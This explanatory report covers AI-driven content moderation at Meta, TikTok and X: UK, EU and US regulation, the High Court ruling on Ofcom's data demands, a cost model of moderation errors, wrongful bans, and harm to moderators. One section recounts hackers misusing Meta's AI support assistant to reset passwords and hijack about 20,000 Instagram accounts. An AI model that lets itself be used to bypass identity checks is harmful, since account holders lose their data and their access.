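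TikTok probably had to assess the cuts, at least if the London team handled a substantial share of the moderation for UK users. It could argue that losing a few hundred people from a safety workforce of tens of thousands was not a significant change. But it also told MPs that its analysis showed AI would have a "positive impact on user safety", Nation.Cymru reported. If TikTok expects the change to make users safer, it can hardly claim that the effect on safety is too small to assess.

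Ofcom has since opened an investigation into whether TikTok protects children from harmful content, according to its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*. Ofcom has not linked the investigation to the job cuts. Investigators might still look at staffing if they find that TikTok's moderation failed.

On 6 October 2026, Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had met its duty to adequately assess the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it. The case could show how much evidence Ofcom expects from a company before a change. It will not settle how the duty applies to moderation changes that users don't see, because Instants is a product that people use directly.

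### The case over Ofcom's data demands

In February 2026 Ofcom sent information notices to Meta, TikTok and X under section 100 of the Online Safety Act, which lets it demand information it needs for its online safety work. The notices covered six kinds of data, including user numbers, moderation, and appeals by UK users, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom asked how many posts the companies had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. The data had to go back to January 2024.

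The companies asked the High Court to rule the notices unlawful. X called its notice "the most burdensome information request X has received from any regulator" and estimated that complying would cost millions of pounds. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, Meta objected that Ofcom wanted detailed information on seven Meta services for no clearly defined purpose. Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new rules were working and had already narrowed its request.

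The companies also argued that Ofcom was avoiding the limits of a more specific power. The Act has a separate system of transparency reports, which covers less information than the notices did and could not have started before June 2026. The judges accepted that a regulator may not use a general power to get around safeguards on a specific one, but found that these two powers had different purposes. Transparency reports exist to inform the public, whereas Ofcom wanted this information mainly for its own use.

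TikTok argued that Ofcom had made up its mind too early. It claimed Ofcom had wanted its own database of platform information since at least late 2024 and had looked for a legal justification afterward. The court accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the data for some time. But a regulator may lean towards a decision as long as it stays open to changing its mind, and Ofcom had consulted before issuing the notices.

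*Tech giants face tougher Ofcom demands after High Court ruling* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the argument about cost failed because the companies had not shown how much extra work the notices required beyond their existing duties under the Act. The judges also held that Ofcom may collect information to help it decide what to do, before it has a particular investigation or rule change in mind. Ofcom can therefore look for changes in moderation quality after staff cuts without first having to suspect a breach.

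The High Court refused Meta and TikTok permission to challenge Ofcom's demands for data (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands*). A company that withholds information or breaks its safety duties risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ten percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion would be about $20.1 billion, though Meta is challenging in a separate case how Ofcom calculates fees and fines.

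No appeal had been reported by early November. TikTok said it was considering the judgment and Meta said it was disappointed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Companies normally have seven days to ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal after a refusal of this kind, so one of them may have applied without announcing it.

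### What the data could reveal

Platforms already publish the number of posts they remove, but a fall in removals is hard to interpret without knowing what users saw. Suppose a platform cuts its UK moderators, and its removals then fall from 100,000 posts a month to 80,000. If fewer users also see harmful content, people are probably posting less of it, but if more users see it, the platform is probably missing more. Data on appeals would help reveal wrongful removals, since a sharp rise in successful appeals could mean that the new system removes more permitted posts.

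The starting date comes before both Meta's looser rules of January 2025 and TikTok's London cuts, so Ofcom could check whether exposure to harmful content changed after each. It would need later data to study Meta's switch to LLMs, which the company announced after Ofcom had sent the notices.

The figures could share the weaknesses of published prevalence estimates, which depend on each company's own rules and on who or what labels the sample. Other changes at TikTok could also hide the effect of losing the London moderators.

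The public may never see the companies' individual figures. UK law generally prohibits Ofcom from disclosing what it learns about a particular business unless the business consents or a legal exception applies. Ofcom could use the data to decide whether to investigate, and might publish combined findings. Outside researchers would have to rely on transparency reports and the access platforms choose to give them. TikTok told MPs in March 2026 that about 1,000 researchers worldwide used its research tool.

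### Why US law leaves errors to the companies

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Someone who is defamed on Facebook can usually sue the author but not Meta. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this protection even though the victim had told the company about the posts. A platform therefore seldom pays damages for failing to remove a harmful post, whether a person or a model made the mistake.

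Platforms also have strong protection when they wrongly remove a post. Section 230 shields them from liability for removals made in good faith. The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, so it protects a private company's choice of what to publish. If a classifier mislabels a user's video and the platform removes it, the user generally has no legal right to have it restored.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms could moderate. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform makes a protected editorial choice when it applies its own content rules to a feed. A law that set a maximum error rate would probably face the same objection, because the state would have to decide which removals were mistakes.

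Replacing people with AI might weaken that protection. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relies on a language model to determine what counts as hateful, a question the Court did not answer. A platform that gives the model a detailed written policy has a better claim that the decisions are its own, particularly if its staff check that the model follows it.

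The First Amendment also limits laws that only require disclosure. California's AB 587 required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court found that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment. California then agreed not to enforce them. Platforms still file reports in California on their terms of service, but no general US law requires them to publish precision, recall or the number of moderators for each language.

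### The 48-hour rule and other exceptions

Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal law. Platforms must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, a task that suits matching software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces these requirements.

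The Act punishes slow removal much more than wrongful removal. A platform is not liable for taking down a lawful image in good faith. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 removal requests, 100 of them for images the law doesn't cover. If staff spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the work would take about 167 hours. Software that approved every request would save that time and meet the deadline, but it would wrongly remove 100 images. The Act doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal to the people who posted them.

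Many US states have passed laws to protect children online. New York and California, for example, restrict personalised feeds for minors. These laws mostly regulate product design and don't set standards for moderation staff.

### Lawsuits over harm to children

People who sue over product design can sometimes avoid Section 230, because they blame the platform's own features rather than its users' posts. In a Los Angeles trial in early 2026, a 20-year-old woman claimed that compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube had worsened her depression. Inforrm reported that hers was one of thousands of similar lawsuits. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million.

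That sum is tiny for either company, but 2,000 awards of that size would total $12 billion. The risk of such awards gives platforms a reason to assess features before launch. It gives them less reason to keep moderators, because Section 230 seems much more likely to block a claim that a company employed too few people to remove harmful posts.

A New Mexico case is more relevant to what companies claim about AI. The same month, a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection law. The state had accused Meta of misleading users about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. A state could bring a similar claim if a company told users that its AI made fewer mistakes than people when its own tests showed otherwise. The company could avoid that risk by publishing less about its error rates, so these laws may discourage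 openness as well as false claims.

### Federal pressure against removals

The Trump administration has pressed platforms to remove less content. In February 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into what it called "tech censorship" and invited users to report lost accounts and income. That August its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned large technology companies that they might break US law if they censored Americans to comply with the DSA or the Online Safety Act. A company can reduce that risk by applying EU and UK requirements only to users in the EU and UK.

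The US government has also targeted trust and safety workers. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. Officials could refuse visas to applicants they found responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States.

This pressure gives platforms more reason to loosen their rules than to replace reviewers, though it may make specialists harder to recruit. Under the First Amendment, officials may not force a platform to carry posts it doesn't want or to remove lawful ones. But a company that depends on the government for contracts or trade policy may comply with its demands without a legal order.

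### Who must measure, publish and justify errors

The table compares the main duties for the largest platforms.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure errors | Yes, for automated tools | Ofcom's codes recommend accuracy targets and monitoring | No general duty |
| Publish errors | Yes, for automated tools, by language | Only if Ofcom requires it in a transparency report | No general duty |
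| Justify a major change to moderation | In a yearly risk assessment; a duty to do so beforehand is disputed | In a risk assessment before any significant change | No general duty |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Varies by law |

None of the three requires platforms to publish separate error rates for human reviewers and the AI that replaces them. The UK comes closest to making that comparison possible. Ofcom's accuracy targets apply to moderation as a whole, including human review, and after the High Court ruling Ofcom could ask for both sets of results without first opening an investigation.

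## Who bears the risk that remains?

Residual risk, the harm that a platform's safeguards fail to prevent, falls mostly on people who cannot easily get compensation from the company. They include users whose accounts the platform closes by mistake, targets of abuse that it misses, and moderators. In several documented cases, Meta restored a wrongly closed account only after a journalist asked about it. AI did not cause all of this harm. Some of the worst failures happened before LLMs took over much of the reviewing, and in at least one case a human reviewer seems to have confirmed a wrongful ban.

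### A simple cost model

A platform that considers only its own costs will choose the threshold and the number of reviewers that make this sum smallest:

platform's cost = (wrong removals × its cost for each) + (missed violations × its cost for each) + labour

A wrong removal might cost the platform a little advertising income because the user posts less, and a missed threat might drive a few people away. The platform doesn't count the harm to the user who loses customers or the person who receives the threat unless a law, advertisers or departing users make it do so.

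Suppose a platform has three ways to moderate 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. A wrong removal costs $10 in total, of which the platform bears $1. A missed violation costs $20 in total, of which the platform bears $3. All the figures are invented.

| | Wrong removals | Missed violations | Labour | Cost to the platform | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, low threshold | 60 | 10 | $0 | $90 | $800 |
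| Software alone, high threshold | 10 | 40 | $0 | $130 | $900 |
| Software and reviewers | 12 | 12 | $300 | $348 | $660 |

The platform would choose software alone with a low threshold. Compared with keeping reviewers, it saves $258, while other people's costs rise by $398.

Human reviewers are not always the better choice. If they cost $500, the total cost to everyone would be $860, and dropping them would be right even after counting the harm to others. An LLM that made the same decisions for $30 would be better than all three options. A contractor that made them for $30 would look just as good, unless the total also included harm to its workers. Loosening the rules also lowers the platform's costs because fewer posts count as violations, but the newly allowed posts may hurt people as much as before.

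Making the platform pay for only one kind of mistake can backfire. If each wrong removal cost it $3 instead of $1, its cheapest option would be software with the high threshold, at $150. It would then miss 40 violations instead of 10, and the cost to everyone would rise from $800 to $900.

### Meta's sums on scam adverts

Internal documents show that Meta has compared costs in this way for scam adverts. In late 2024 it projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, according to reporting collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta later called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a new one, Which? reported.

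One document forecast fines of up to $1 billion. According to another, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam adverts with higher legal risk, the Reuters article carried by TribLive reports. At that rate, Meta would earn back the largest expected fine in under two months. The second document also states that Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

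Meta required 95% certainty before it banned an advertiser for fraud, and it sometimes charged suspicious advertisers more instead, according to Fortune (2025). That threshold protects honest businesses. But if Meta's estimates were accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers it considered 90% likely to be fraudulent would be frauds, all 100 could keep advertising, and the people cheated by the frauds would bear the losses.

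An ordinary user is worth much less to Meta than an advertiser. Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion comes to less than $70 for each of its more than three billion users. A shop owner can lose far more than that if Meta removes their account by mistake, so Meta has much less reason than the owner to prevent the error.

### Wrongful account bans in 2025 and 2026

During 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook or Instagram, often after accusing them of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*. A woman in Eindhoven lost some of her clients and the Instagram account of her dress shop, which she had spent five years building. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access for 12 days to private Facebook groups where patients exchange advice about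 treatment.

Instagram banned a former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, under its child exploitation policy in May. Ryan, who worried that the police would come to his door, appealed for a month. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and decided he had broken the rules. Instagram restored his account and apologised at the end of July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case.

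Meta admitted in June 2025 that a "technical error" had wrongly suspended some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem, according to the BBC's *'There is a problem'*. In July it announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. Some users thought their accounts had been included in these removals by mistake, among them the owner of a children's gym in California, who also lost his dog's Instagram account (ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025)). If 1% of the removals were wrong, Meta falsely linked more than 6,000 accounts to the sexual exploitation of children.

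The complaints continued in 2026. Camille Hanson runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged her accounts for fraud and deception, then rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not appeal again, Constantin reports, citing the *New York Times*. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. By July, over 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

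A ban on one account can extend to accounts linked to it. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin whose Facebook account Meta closed without giving a specific reason. Because he had linked other accounts to it, he also lost the Instagram pages of a podcast on queer and migrant subjects and of a business that rents equipment to queer and trans artists. When he tried to appeal, he received a message saying that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not sent any.

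The founder of PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to support staff. She reached a person once, and that person couldn't help. Festivals began to doubt that her organisation was stable, and some stopped answering.

Critics in Germany accuse Meta of censorship because many of the bans hit queer and progressive accounts. The cases do not show that Meta targets these users, since people with other views may lose accounts just as often. Unintentional bias is plausible, though, because some moderation models treat the mere name of a minority group as a sign of hate.

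It is also unclear how many of the bans the newer AI caused. The Art Newspaper (2026) reports that account deletions have increased since Meta started using AI instead of people. But the 2025 wave came before Meta's March 2026 announcement of AI-first enforcement, and Meta says its older tools banned all five accounts that the *New York Times* asked about. If Meta is right, LLMs did not cause those five mistakes. The victims still faced an appeals process that failed to correct the errors.

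Meta says people make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account, but many banned users believe no person reviewed their appeals. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guaranteed human oversight and got no answer. Meta and the users could both be partly right if a person approves an AI system's recommendation in a few seconds.

The press cases are a very small part of the total. In the first half of 2025 alone, Meta restored about 860,000 Facebook accounts in the EU after their owners appealed without a journalist's help, so the appeals process does correct many mistakes. But publicity makes a wrongful ban more damaging to the company, which may be why a question from the BBC could get an account restored within hours when months of appeals had failed.

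### The Oversight Board's first account case

In June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on a closed account for the first time, having previously reviewed only decisions about content. Meta chose the case, which was far from a typical wrongful ban. The Instagram account had over 70,000 followers and had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban but criticised how Meta closes accounts in general (*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026).

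Meta had almost no penalties between a mild one and a permanent ban. It does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It had restricted this account ten times, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live, which does little to deter someone who posts threats as ordinary images. Meta also contradicted itself about its penalties, stating on one page that a user might lose the ability to post for 30 days after five violations and on another that this might happen after ten.

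More than 750 people sent the Board comments, mostly about their own bans. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material, and others said hackers had used their accounts. Board member Michael McConnell wrote that appeals are often "opaque, impractical or unavailable", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles instead of formal recommendations. They say that companies should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them explain their appeal in writing, and prioritize human review in borderline cases. Meta's own summary, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), presents the review as progress on "account appealability". Yet the Board's current rules don't allow it to accept an appeal from a user who has lost an account,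 so none of the 750 could have brought a case.

### Accounts hijacked through Meta's AI support assistant

In spring 2026, hackers misused Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. The breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people, according to the company's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).

SecurityWeek reports that the true number could be lower, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the password resets that Meta counted. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) cites *New York Times* figures of about 34,000 affected users, of whom roughly 20,000 had their accounts compromised. The two figures would explain why press reports differ.

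The hackers could see contact details, dates of birth and private messages, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. They took over the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, among others. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to report the problem to a person. Meta offered those affected no identity-theft protection, according to the Maine entry.

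Meta said that the assistant had worked as intended and that a bug elsewhere in the recovery system had let the attackers past an identity check. The distinction matters to engineers, because a better language model would not have fixed the bug, but it matters less to the account holders. Meta had given an automated assistant the power to reset passwords without making sure that the check worked. Impostors also fool human support staff, but they have to fool one employee at a time, whereas the attackers exploited the same software flaw thousands of times.

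Some commentators, including Gergely in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, attribute the failure and other embarrassing outages to Meta's layoffs and reassignments at the time. The layoffs of 20 May cannot have caused a breach that began in April, but they may have slowed the response. Meta paused the recovery tool involved and kept expanding its other AI support.

### Targets of abuse and children

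The journalist in the Oversight Board case was in danger because Meta had missed the threats. She complained to Meta employees she knew, who twice got specialists to look at the account. On the first review, Meta removed a sexual insult but missed the two bullseye images, which it found only on the second. The Board observed that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

A platform's mistakes often endanger people who receive threats or deter them from speaking. The Board cites a survey in which over 40% of women journalists had experienced offline harm linked to online attacks. In research on the effects of such attacks, 30% of those surveyed censored themselves and 20% withdrew from online interaction altogether. Readers also lose the articles that journalists decide not to write, a loss that a platform's error statistics do not record.

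Advertisers can shift some of this risk back to the company, as happened at X. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from a network of internet-rights groups, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that the use of slurs for gay men rose by 58% and for transgender people by 62% after X cut staff. X had also restored banned accounts and changed its approach to moderation, so the staff cuts may explain only part of the increase. X sued the Center, claiming that its work had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A court dismissed the case in March 2024.

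Children are even less able to hold a platform responsible, since they seldom know how to complain and may not understand what is happening to them. In July 2026 a BBC investigation found adverts on Instagram that promoted child abuse. Meta replied that it did not "knowingly and deliberately" target adverts featuring children and had removed the ones that broke its rules, according to MediaPost's *Meta Says It Did Not 'Knowingly' Run Ads Promoting Child Abuse* (2026). These were paid adverts, so Meta had a chance to check them before anyone saw them.

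A low threshold for banning accounts is easy to defend when a missed case could mean the abuse of a child, but it also leads to more false accusations against people like Ryan. A platform that chooses a low threshold knows this, and it could reduce the damage by having trained staff review those bans within hours. Meta banned Ryan in May and did not correct the mistake until the end of July.

### Speakers of poorly served languages

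Some of the worst known harm followed from a shortage of reviewers long before LLMs. In 2018, anti-Muslim posts spread on Facebook in Sri Lanka before and during riots. Three people reportedly died, and rioters destroyed 232 homes. Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the majority language, according to a consultancy hired by Meta and cited by APC. Local groups had reported inflammatory posts, mostly without result. Facebook apologised two years after the riots.

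The UN found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in spreading hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled the country in 2017. A year later, Reuters still found at least 1,000 posts in Burmese on Facebook that attacked the Rohingya or other Muslims.

These cases support hiring people who know the language and the country, but they do not show that AI is worse than people. Even a mediocre LLM might have caught posts that two reviewers had no time to see, though people would still have had to explain the local insults and rumours in its instructions and answer the groups that were sending warnings.

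A later test suggests that Meta's checks remained weak. In 2024, investigators submitted 22 adverts containing anti-Muslim abuse in English and four Indian languages, some calling for Muslims to be killed. Meta approved 14, and three more after small changes that left the message intact. The test did not include ordinary posts or measure how well human reviewers would have done. But Meta reviews adverts before they run and has more users in India than in any other country, so neither a lack of time nor a small audience is a good excuse.

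The cost model helps explain the neglect. A platform earns less from a user in a poor country, and so loses less when that user leaves, but a good reviewer or a labelled test set in a small language still costs money. AI should help by lowering the cost of covering each language. But a company that had little reason to hire Sinhala reviewers has equally little reason to check whether its AI gets Sinhala right, because the people it fails can seldom impose a cost on it.

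### Moderators who keep the work and those who lose it

In Barcelona, moderators who reviewed TikTok videos for the contractor Majorel have been suing it since 2025 over harm they say the work caused them. One lawyer represents about 30 current and former moderators, according to La Brèche's *Face aux contenus traumatisants, les modérateurs de TikTok se rebiffent* (2026). The videos they reviewed included beheadings, rapes, suicides and torture. A young Belgian woman told the newspaper that two years after her dismissal she still took antidepressants and seldom left home. A Spanish man resigned in 2024 after he became irritable with his family and began to feel violent urges.

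In 2023, more than 180 former Facebook moderators in Nairobi sued Meta and its contractors after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the case go ahead. A psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. Because they were all suing, the diagnoses can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators in general, but they are strong evidence that the work can make many people ill.

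These cases are the best argument for replacing moderators with AI. TikTok told MPs that 76% less graphic violent or sexual material now reached its moderators. Whether the remaining moderators are better off depends on how many the company keeps.

Suppose 100 moderators review 100,000 videos a day, of which 5,000 are disturbing, so each moderator sees 50 disturbing videos. An AI system then takes on 80,000 of the videos, including 3,800 of the disturbing ones, which leaves 1,200 disturbing videos for the moderators. If the company keeps all 100 moderators, each now sees 12 a day, but if it keeps only 20, each sees 60, more than before. In both cases, the company could truthfully report a 76% reduction in the number of disturbing videos reviewed by people.

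The remaining videos are also likely to be harder to judge, so moderators may need to watch them closely and more than once. Lower daily targets and longer breaks would partly make up for this, but they would also reduce the savings.

Moderators who are dismissed no longer have to watch disturbing content, but they lose their wages and any counselling that came with the job. The Belgian moderator was still ill at least two years after her job ended. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that she saw videos of rape and animal abuse on the job and that she will never let her children use the app.

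Having fewer people watch torture is a gain, and probably a large one. It mostly benefits people the companies would otherwise have hired. Those who lose their jobs benefit little unless they also get severance pay and treatment. Workers in lower-wage countries don't benefit at all if the company sends them the videos instead of giving the work to AI.

### Fact-checkers

Meta has stopped paying its US fact-checking partners and pays those elsewhere less than before. It can still show users links to fact-checkers' work for free, because the volunteers who write its Community Notes can cite published fact-checks.

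A company has no general duty to fund journalism, and a fact-checker that depends on one platform for its income was always at risk. But if several of these organisations close, their loss will also affect notes on platforms that had no part in Meta's decision.

### Making companies bear more of the cost

Human review of appeals would help wrongly banned users most directly. EFF argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be transparent and easy to appeal, and York and McSherry (2026) return to that argument in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, now that the automation has become permanent. The cost to Meta looks modest. Facebook users in the EU appealed 3.8 million account closures in the first half of 2025. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each appeal, Meta would need about 700 people. At the London moderators' wage, they would cost around £18 million a year, or about 0.01% of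 Meta's revenue.

The main objection to guaranteeing human review is that it would encourage fraudsters to flood the system with appeals, since most of the accounts Meta closes are fake. Ten times as many appeals would still cost only about 0.1% of revenue, but honest users would wait longer. A platform could prioritize accounts that are several years old or that it has accused of a serious crime. Reviewers also have to do more than glance at each case, since Ryan's appeal seems to have reached a person and failed anyway.

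Compensation would make other people's losses a direct cost to the company. Meta would have owed €86 million at €100 for each of the 860,000 EU accounts it restored in those six months. However, if Meta owed the money only when it admitted a mistake, it would have a reason to admit fewer, so an outside body would have to decide disputed cases. Paying only for wrongful removals would also encourage platforms to miss more abuse, as in the example with the $3 charge.

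The law makes it difficult to hold platforms liable for both kinds of mistake. In the United States, Section 230 blocks most claims over posts that a platform leaves up. In the EU, users can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Digital Services Act, but a single wrong decision is not necessarily a breach.

Moderators have a simpler case, because their injuries come from their work. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit covering about 11,250 US moderators, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Platforms usually argue in their defence that the contractor employed the moderators. A law that made both the platform and the contractor liable would remove much of the advantage of outsourcing the risk, though platforms might respond by replacing the remaining moderators with AI sooner.

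Audits would let someone outside the company check its claims. The August 2026 settlement between Meta and US states over child safety would require an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to speak to the states' attorneys general, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The settlement would also bar Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. When announcing the agreement, the California Attorney General said it needed court approval.

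That lawsuit concerned features that keep children using the apps, not moderation, so the auditor may never examine how well Meta's AI reviews posts. In the settlement, Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. That is about $1.2 billion a year, more than twice what 15,000 reviewers would cost at the London wage. Two months later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass further protections for minors (Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*).

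Critics of audits usually object that the company pays the auditor, who may want to keep the contract and may check whether procedures exist instead of whether decisions are right. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and billing the company. To check whether decisions are right, the auditor could have independent reviewers label a random sample of them.

Published error rates would cost less than a full audit and would let users and advertisers compare platforms. They would be most useful if companies reported them separately for each language and for account closures, where a mistake does more damage than wrongly removing one post. Companies object that offenders could use detailed figures to find a system's weakest part. That is a good reason to keep thresholds and detection signals secret, but a yearly error rate for bullying in Portuguese, for example,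 would help an offender very little.

A more serious problem is that a company that looks hard for its mistakes will report more of them than one that doesn't, and may lose advertisers as a result. Regulators would therefore have to set the definitions and sampling method for all companies, and check some of the labels themselves.
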